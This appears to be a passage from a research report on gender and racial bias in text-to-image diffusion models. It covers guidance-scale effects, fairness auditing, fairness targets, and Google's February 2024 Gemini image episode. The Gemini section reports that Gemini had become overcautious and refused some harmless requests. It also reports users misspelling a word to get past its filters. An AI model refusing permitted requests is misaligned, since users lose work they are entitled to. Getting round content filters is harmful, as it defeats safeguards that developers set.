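| 5 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 49% |

In the last column, men are a majority of the engineers but a larger majority of people in general. Being male is therefore evidence against being an engineer, so guidance lowers men's share.

Real samplers do not reproduce the target distribution, so these figures are not forecasts. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* cites work showing that two common samplers give different results and that neither matches the target distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) analyzes simple mathematical examples and finds that strong guidance pushes samples toward the points of a class that lie farthest from the other classes. By analogy, a strongly guided picture of a nurse would show a nurse who looks as little as possible like people in other jobs.

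### One model, above and below its data

Roos and colleagues tested guidance on models whose training shares they had set. In one set of handwritten digits, each of two kinds of digit was paired with its own background color, red or green, in 90% or 99% of its training pictures. Software can read a background color from the pixels, so this test avoids the uncertainty of judging gender or race from a face.

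In one experiment, researchers trained a model and then changed only the sampling settings. The assigned color appeared less often than in the training data with low guidance and few denoising steps, and more often with high guidance. An auditor would therefore report that the model reduced or amplified the skew in its data, depending on the settings tested.

The number of steps itself had a large effect. In one digit experiment, changing it raised the share of pictures with the assigned color from 46% to 74%. It is unclear how these figures compare with the training data. The caption gives a training share of 99.5%, which would make both large reductions, but the text describes a change from reduction to amplification.

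Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler taking few, large steps makes numerical errors early, which push some pictures toward rarer combinations before later steps clean up the details. This hypothesis fits their finding that a digit's color becomes recognizable while the picture is still very noisy. Extra noise affected the colors when it was added partway through the process, but hardly at all when it was added at the very start or end.

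Roos and colleagues also used a set of faces in which most people labeled "young" were women and most labeled "old" were men. They report this correlation as 95% in their description of the data and in one caption, but as 99.5% in two other captions. If 97% of the generated faces followed the pattern, the model would have amplified a correlation of 95% but weakened one of 99.5%. They may have used two versions of the set, but they describe only one. Because the training share is uncertain for the faces, the digit results are better evidence.

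The researchers also tested a larger model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, by asking it for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varying the number of steps from 6 to 250. Men's share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. Women's share therefore fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, a loss of about three quarters. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers counted between 673 and 7,127 pictures at each setting. Pictures made in very few steps also look worse, which could have affected the gender labels, but men's share kept rising after the picture-quality score had leveled off.

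Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, because that would have meant repeating Seshadri and colleagues' caption matching. The lawyer test therefore shows that the output share depends on the settings, but not whether any setting amplified the training share.

A model's output share thus depends on its settings, so an audit should report the guidance scale, sampler and number of steps along with the prompt. The right settings depend on the audit's purpose. Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps brings the output closest to the distribution the model learned. An auditor who wants to know what users see should use the default settings.

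Caution about the word "amplification" is also useful in practice, because developers can't tell from an audit against labor data whether to change the training data or the way they train and sample the model.

### Which group gains

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar digit experiment with a wider range of training shares. Red versions made up 20% to 80% of the training pictures, depending on the digit. With guidance off, the output shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares, and the gap grew as the guidance scale increased. About two thirds of that growth came between the two lowest scales, so an audit that starts at a moderate scale can miss most of it.

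They also guided one diffusion model with a separate classifier, an older method. When they swapped in a classifier trained on data with the color shares reversed, the same diffusion model's output shifted in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that the guidance set the direction of the shift.

Guidance does not always favor the majority, as the last column of the table suggests. An extreme example is the set of ten-color digits that Roos and colleagues tested, in which 90% of the training nines were gray, which is in the middle of the color range. Strong guidance pushed colors away from the middle, and gray disappeared from the sampled nines. Roos and colleagues therefore considered this set unsuitable for studying guidance.

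Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance in larger models, using 25 occupations with four wordings each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 96% of cases for mostly male occupations, but raised the share of women in only 40% of cases for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%. Stronger guidance tended to raise women's share only when they already made up more than about 61% to 63% of the low-guidance pictures.

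Kim and colleagues attribute this to both models leaning female when the prompt is empty. If women are common in pictures in general, being male does more to distinguish an occupation, and guidance exaggerates that difference. When they shifted the empty prompt toward men to test this, the dividing line moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. A developer who added women to the training pictures as a whole, without changing the pictures of engineers, could therefore get fewer women when generating engineers with strong guidance.

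The shifts are smaller than in the simplified table but still substantial. For 33 occupations in FLUX.2, women's share varied by an average of 15.9 points between scales of 1 and 5. Other researchers had adjusted a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to show more equal numbers of women and men at a scale of 7.5, but women's share in its images still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5.

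### Small models and commercial ones

Small models are good for establishing causes, because a researcher can change one setting and hold the rest constant. They are much less useful for predicting the size of an effect in a commercial system. The digit models learned from a handful of labels, whereas a commercial generator takes free text, often uses a text encoder trained on other data, and may go through several rounds of further training. Its developer may also rewrite prompts. Because of these differences, the 2-point gap that Kim and colleagues measured for unguided digits can't be used as an estimate of the gap for engineers in FLUX.2.

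Even the presence or absence of an effect in small models may not carry over to larger ones. In Roos and colleagues' small models, the number of sampling steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh random noise as it ran, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered without added noise.

The effect of guidance has better support, since it also appears in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, large models whose weights researchers can download. The training data for these models are not public, so Kim and colleagues could measure how guidance changed the output but not how far the unguided output was from the data. Outsiders often cannot measure even the effect of guidance when a service hides its sampling settings.

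### Auditing a range of settings

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a model by its worst result over a chosen set of guidance scales. At each scale, software scores how masculine each picture looks from 0 to 1, and the auditor measures how far the average score is from 0.5. The result is the largest of these gaps, with a margin of error that accounts for testing several scales. The model passes if the whole range within that margin is at or below a tolerance, here 0.10, and fails if the whole range is above it.

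| Prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Range for the largest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | Fails |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | Fails |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | Inconclusive |

The lawyers looked too masculine and the librarians too feminine to meet the 0.5 standard. That standard is a target, not the training share, so missing it doesn't show that the model amplified an imbalance in its training data.

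Testing many scales takes a lot of computing, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small program to predict the final score without generating the picture. It was 19.4 times faster, taking 0.26 seconds per sample instead of 5.04. That comparison excludes building the predictor, which required at least 6,000 full runs for each prompt (1,000 starting points at six scales). An audit of 1,000 pictures at each of eight scales would need only 8,000 full runs without the predictor, so the method is useful mainly for larger or repeated audits.

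The margins of error also leave out the predictor's own errors. In tests at new scales, its scores differed from the real ones by up to 0.093 on one measure of distance, almost as much as the tolerance. Errors that large would not bring the lawyer or librarian results within the tolerance, but they could easily change the outcome in a close case such as the scientist.

### Generated images as training data

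One model's output share can become part of the next model's training share. The FLUX 3 training data, for example, include pictures from earlier FLUX models. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave real photographs to LLaVA, which described each person's emotion or activity in up to about 60 words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then made a new picture from the description alone.

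In RAF-DB, a set of close-up faces, women were 59% of the people labeled happy in the original photographs and 92% in the generated pictures. The share of happy people aged 40 or over fell from 25% to 8%, and the share of Asian people from 16% to 0.7%. These changes occurred in a single pass. The researchers ran five passes only in a small test that began with text, where successive descriptions and pictures soon became very similar. The experiment therefore does not show that women's share rises further with each pass.

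They repeat the figures of 59% and 92% for PHASE, a set of wider scenes, but their own counts give about 50% and 77%. These counts come from a test of emotion and activity recognition that covered a slightly different selection of pictures.

| Label and set | Women in the originals | Women in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, close-up faces | 61% | 94% |
| Anger, close-up faces | 34% | 84% |
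| Happiness, wider scenes | 50% | 77% |
| Anger, wider scenes | 14% | 57% |
| Sports, wider scenes | 9% | 20% |

Software labeled the generated pictures, while the originals came with labels from their datasets. This difference is unlikely to explain the result for happy faces, because the software would have had to label about 80% of the men as women.

Dogan and colleagues link the rise in the share of women in the emotion images to the stereotype that women are more emotional. A simpler explanation also fits the counts. The descriptions mostly used "person" or "they", which left gender to the generator, and the share of women rose for happiness, anger and sports alike. In both sets, angry people went from mostly men to mostly women. For happy close-up faces, a person's gender in the original photograph barely predicted the gender in the new picture. The process seems to have replaced the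 original shares with the generator's own defaults instead of exaggerating them.

For a training set that mixes real and generated pictures, the new training share is a weighted average:

new training share = (1 − *f*) × share in real pictures + *f* × share in generated pictures

where *f* is the fraction of generated pictures. If happy faces are 59% women in the real pictures and 92% in the generated ones, the combined share is 66% when a fifth of the pictures are generated and 76% when half are. Dogan and colleagues did not train a new model on their pictures, so they did not test what would happen next. A new model might reproduce the 66% or drift from it, and its output would also depend on the guidance scale.

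## Choosing a target: equal, proportional or declared shares

Even if a developer knew every measured share in the pilot example, deciding how many women the generator ought to show would take a further judgment, such as "pictures should match the workforce".

Audits often choose a target without stating the judgment behind it. Cho, Zala and Bansal, for example, measure how far pictures are from an "unbiased uniform distribution" (quoted in Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026, *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*). That phrase defines equal shares as unbiased. Smith and colleagues call such targets "largely undefended" in the studies they reviewed. They also warn that a generator can meet a 50% target and still serve a group badly.

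### Which targets audits use

The survey by Smith and colleagues describes three kinds of target. Demographic parity means equal shares for every group regardless of their real shares, proportional representation means shares that match outside statistics, and performance parity means equally good pictures of every group. The survey cites four studies for each of the first two, which shows that both are in regular use, but it gives no totals, so it is unclear which is more common. Audits in which people count pictures by hand often compare pictures of jobs and university courses with workforce or enrollment figures. Automated audits use both equal and proportional targets.

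Richter and colleagues noticed that researchers mostly use an even split for attributes that official statistics don't cover, such as facial expressions or where people stand in a picture. Auditors therefore seem to choose a target partly based on what data they have, which is convenient but doesn't justify the target ethically.

Few studies define how close to the target is close enough. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which only measures distance from the target, from "threshold fairness", which adds a tolerance and a pass-or-fail rule, and they name two studies as the clearest examples of threshold fairness. However, they list Naik and Nushi's audit under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. They also cite the 2023 audit by Bianchi and colleagues as an example of a model departing from its training data, although that audit compared occupations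 with official statistics.

### The case for each target

People who favor proportional shares want accurate pictures. Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction between a truthful system, whose output matches facts about the world, and an honest one, whose output matches what it learned from its data. A generator that makes 10% of its pilots women is truthful about pilots. Richter and colleagues also quote researchers who compared generated pharmacists with Australian data and complained that the white men in the images were "not representative of the diversity of pharmacists in Australia today". On this view, a wrong share matters because viewers may believe it, and pictures seem to shift beliefs at least slightly.

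But real shares partly result from past exclusion, and a generator that matches them keeps showing people the results. Crime is the hardest case. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) refuse to use arrest or poverty figures as targets because these reflect "systemic factors (e.g., policing patterns)". A defender of proportional shares can reply that showing an imbalance does not endorse it, and that hiding it may make people think it has gone away. This reply is reasonable for pilots, but it does not justify matching arrest figures, which are a poor measure of who commits crimes.

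Supporters of equal shares focus on what a model produces when the user doesn't specify a person's group. If the prompt "a doctor" nearly always produces a white man, white men are the default and users have to request anyone else explicitly. Equal shares remove that default and avoid repeating old hiring patterns in new pictures. Friedrich and colleagues, who developed the correction method Fair Diffusion, write that they "assumed statistical parity to be fair". Hacker and colleagues leave the choice of measure open but say that we should "ask for more diversity than what current models often offer".

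Equal shares are a problematic target because they depend on how the auditor divides people up. White people get 50% of the pictures if the racial categories are white and non-white, but 14% if there are seven categories. Cho and colleagues' target gives each of ten skin tones a tenth of the pictures, so a scale with more light shades would require more light-skinned people. Equal shares can also be unrealistic, as with the baseline that made three quarters of workers disabled. A supporter can limit the rule to attributes with few, familiar categories, and can answer that a picture of "a nurse" is not a statistic, though that answer is weaker if viewers do learn from pictures.

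Friedrich and colleagues suggest that temporarily giving a group more than an equal share, for instance in advertisements, could make people more aware of discrimination. Richter and colleagues found no audit that uses such over-representation as its standard.

Comparing outputs with training data tests whether a system is honest in the sense above. The obvious objection to treating the training share as a social aim is that hardly anyone believes the web contains the right number of women engineers. Researchers who present the comparison only as a test of the model do not have to answer this objection. A model without amplification can still have a problem, since a model that copies a collection in which 9% of pilots are women would pass the test.

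The last position lets the user or the developer choose the target, as long as they state it. Nizam and Davis write that "any target distribution is normative" and aim only to make it "explicit and auditable". A schoolbook publisher could then choose equal shares, and a labor economist could choose the shares in the workforce. Nizam and Davis concede that someone could also declare a target that excludes a group. Most people who type "a doctor" won't declare a target, so the developer still has to set a default, which users can dispute if the developer publishes it.

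### What users say they want

Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 factual questions, such as how many of 10 firefighters are men. Nine of these were meant to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 generated images of one group: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves or terrorists. Each image showed 10 people, from no women to all women, and participants said which mix was appropriate.

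| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Exactly their own estimate of the real mix | 26% |
| Only the majority gender, though they thought the real group was mixed | 14% |
| The minority gender shown more often than the majority | 12% |
| An even split, though they thought the real mix was uneven | 5% |

About another third gave an answer that differed from their own estimate by one person in 10, which could easily be a lapse of memory after 15 questions. Roughly six in ten therefore gave their own estimate or came within one person of it. Women and men showed the same pattern. The 14% who wanted only the majority gender may have been looking for a typical example, a target that the audit literature hardly discusses.

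The study's title says that users prefer "real" proportions, but participants matched what they believed to be real. On average, they estimated that 20% of chief executives were women, while the paper gives about 10% for the 500 largest American companies and labor statistics give more than a quarter for all chief executives. Participants also wanted the share of women to be about 14 percentage points higher than they estimated. Few wanted an exactly even split, but for this job the average preference was closer to one than the average estimate was. Pictures that participants had seen earlier may have shaped their beliefs, and Richter and colleagues say that preferences cannot settle what is ethical.

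### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator that could depict people to its Gemini app. On February 21, users began pointing out that it showed America's Founding Fathers as people of color, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes a request for a German soldier of 1943, with "soldier" misspelled to get past the filters. The resulting images appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) also reports images of a female pope, and of gay couples when users had asked for straight ones. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

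In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

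Google did not publish the shares it was aiming for or say which part of the system it had tuned, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted equal shares, the world's shares or just more variety. Richter and colleagues call the tuning an affirmative action policy that over-represented women or minorities, which goes further than Google's own account.

Whatever the target was, Gemini applied it to requests that differ in what they leave open.

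| Request | What settles who should appear | Does a range of people fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | The developer's target | Yes |
| A Black teacher in a classroom | The user's words | Yes for age and gender, no for race |
| A straight couple | The user's words | Yes for age and race, no for the pairing |
| A German soldier in 1943 | The facts of the period | No for race |

Any fixed target, whether proportional or diverse, fails when a request concerns a place or time where the facts are different. Axios contrasts a request for "a judge" with one for a judge from the 18th century. Women were about half of American judges in the 2025 labor statistics, so a generator that applied this figure to every request containing the word "judge" would show about half of 18th-century judges as women.

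### A target that changes with the prompt

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, offer a measure that allows for this. The auditor first chooses a reference distribution, which is a set of pictures or statistics with the shares that the output should have. The program then goes through many questions about the people shown, such as "is this an older Black woman?", and compares the answers for the generated pictures with those for the reference:

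score = largest value of |average answer in generated pictures − average answer in reference|

If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, each average is a share and the score is the largest gap that any of the questions finds. Looking for the largest gap matters when groups overlap. Suppose the target is equal numbers of white women, white men, Black women and Black men, and a generator makes half its chief executives white women and half Black men. Gender is balanced and race is balanced, so separate checks find nothing, but there are no Black women or white men at all. In tests on seven occupations, Fair Diffusion cut the average score for gender from 1.18 to 0.27, but the score for gender, age and race together fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. Jung and colleagues' own method, which retrains the generator to lower the score, brought the two figures to 0.08 and 0.25. (These scores use a different scale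 from the simple one above, so they can exceed 1.)

The reference can depend on the prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament. A generator that drew only men would match the gender shares of the players exactly but differ from equal shares by 50 percentage points.

One test of the idea used a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. Compared with equal shares, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.40 and Fair Diffusion scored 0.03. Compared with the top 100 Google Images results, they scored 0.69 and 0.32. Fair Diffusion therefore nearly achieved equal shares but was still well short of the Google Images reference.

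Jung and colleagues describe the Google reference as historically accurate and women-only, but the scores do not fit that description. If the reference were all women, an output with equal numbers of women and men would score about 0.5, or 1.0 if the program codes answers as −1 and 1. A score of 0.32 implies that the reference was roughly 80% women, or 65% with the −1 and 1 coding. The reference used the share of women depicted in search results in place of the historical fact.

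The formula doesn't determine the reference, either. Unless they say otherwise, Jung and colleagues use FairFace, a set of photographs balanced by gender, age and race, and write that a reference should ideally be well balanced. Equal shares are the default here too, and someone has to notice when a prompt calls for different ones.

### Stating the target first

Before Nizam and Davis's system generates any pictures, the user chooses a target, which can be equal shares, the shares in a place such as the United States, or a distribution of their own. A language model, GPT-4o in their tests, looks up the relevant groups and reports its sources and its confidence. The system then divides the pictures among more specific prompts. In the paper's example for doctors, the model returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a batch of 100 would include 55 pictures from a prompt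 for a white doctor and 6 from a prompt for a Black doctor. If the model finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types.

Nizam and Davis measure the distance from a target by subtracting each group's target share from its observed share, squaring the differences and adding them up. They tested 30 occupations with 50 pictures per setting and sorted the results into light, medium and dark skin. The equal target was one third for each group.

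| Method | Average error against equal thirds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.129 |
| EntiGen (adds phrases to the prompt) | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN (learns from reference pictures) | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.086 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.030 |

The error fell from 0.129 to 0.030, a reduction of 77%, but squaring makes the change look larger than it is. An error of 0.129 results if one group is 25 points above its one-third share and another is 25 points below. An error of 0.030 results if those gaps are 12 points, so the pictures moved about halfway to the target.

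These figures also measure error against a slightly different target from the one declared. For occupations, "equal" meant equal weight for the racial groups that the language model listed, but the error measures skin tone. Equal numbers of White, Black and Asian people may not produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. Prompts whose target was a mix of skin types test the method better. For "a person suspected of a crime" and a similar prompt, every skin type ended up within 2 percentage points of its 16.7% target.

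EntiGen and ITI-GEN did worse than no correction because they produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis think that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin. They did not test this explanation, but caption writers show the same habit when they put "female" before "mechanic".

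General requests for diversity have even less predictable results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added such requests to prompts for five models. The number of women in 10 pictures of software engineers rose from 0 to 9 in Imagen 4 and from 0 to 10 in Grok-2. Teachers in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from all White to all Asian. These changes are too large to be due to chance, even with only 10 pictures per prompt. A general request for diversity also doesn't state a share, so there is no target to check the result against.

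### What developers have published since

After the Gemini episode, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that "we got it wrong". He promised changes including new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Gemini began generating pictures of people again in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and "clear product principles", but gives no target shares.

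The model's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), describes a modest standard. Google measured the percentage of generic prompts for people whose pictures all fell into one category of perceived age, gender or skin tone. This percentage was lower than Imagen 2's for all three attributes, and the largest drop was from 50% to 15%. A model can do well on this test with very uneven shares. If 10% of the people it draws are women, a set of 20 pictures will include at least one woman 88% of the time.

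OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, for prompts about one person, 79% of the people depicted were men, down from 86% in DALL·E 3, and 67% were white, down from 90%. Only 46% of these prompts produced more than one gender in 20 tries, so many must have produced gender splits far more lopsided than 90 to 10.

OpenAI measures progress by Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups have equal shares. A generator that matched a profession with 10% women would score 0.47 and could raise its score only by showing more women than the profession has. A developer who tries to raise the score is therefore moving toward equal shares, even though OpenAI says that its data do not suggest "a single 'correct' or ideal balance".

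The same document also reports a test of requests that OpenAI thinks should produce no variety, such as "the founding fathers". The new model gave the expected result 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this test "feels inspired by" Gemini's early mistakes. The test does not cover historical groups that were mixed but unequal, for which neither full variety nor none would be right. For open requests, the document says OpenAI eventually aims to adapt the pictures to each user's location. That would bring the target closer to a proportional one, with the population depending on where the user is.

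OpenAI has published less on this subject in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September card for version 2.5 report how well the systems block images that break OpenAI's rules. Neither gives shares by gender, race or skin tone, or says whether the pictures now depend on the user's location. OpenAI may still test for both internally. Auditors can measure the new models' output shares, but OpenAI has not stated a target to compare them with.
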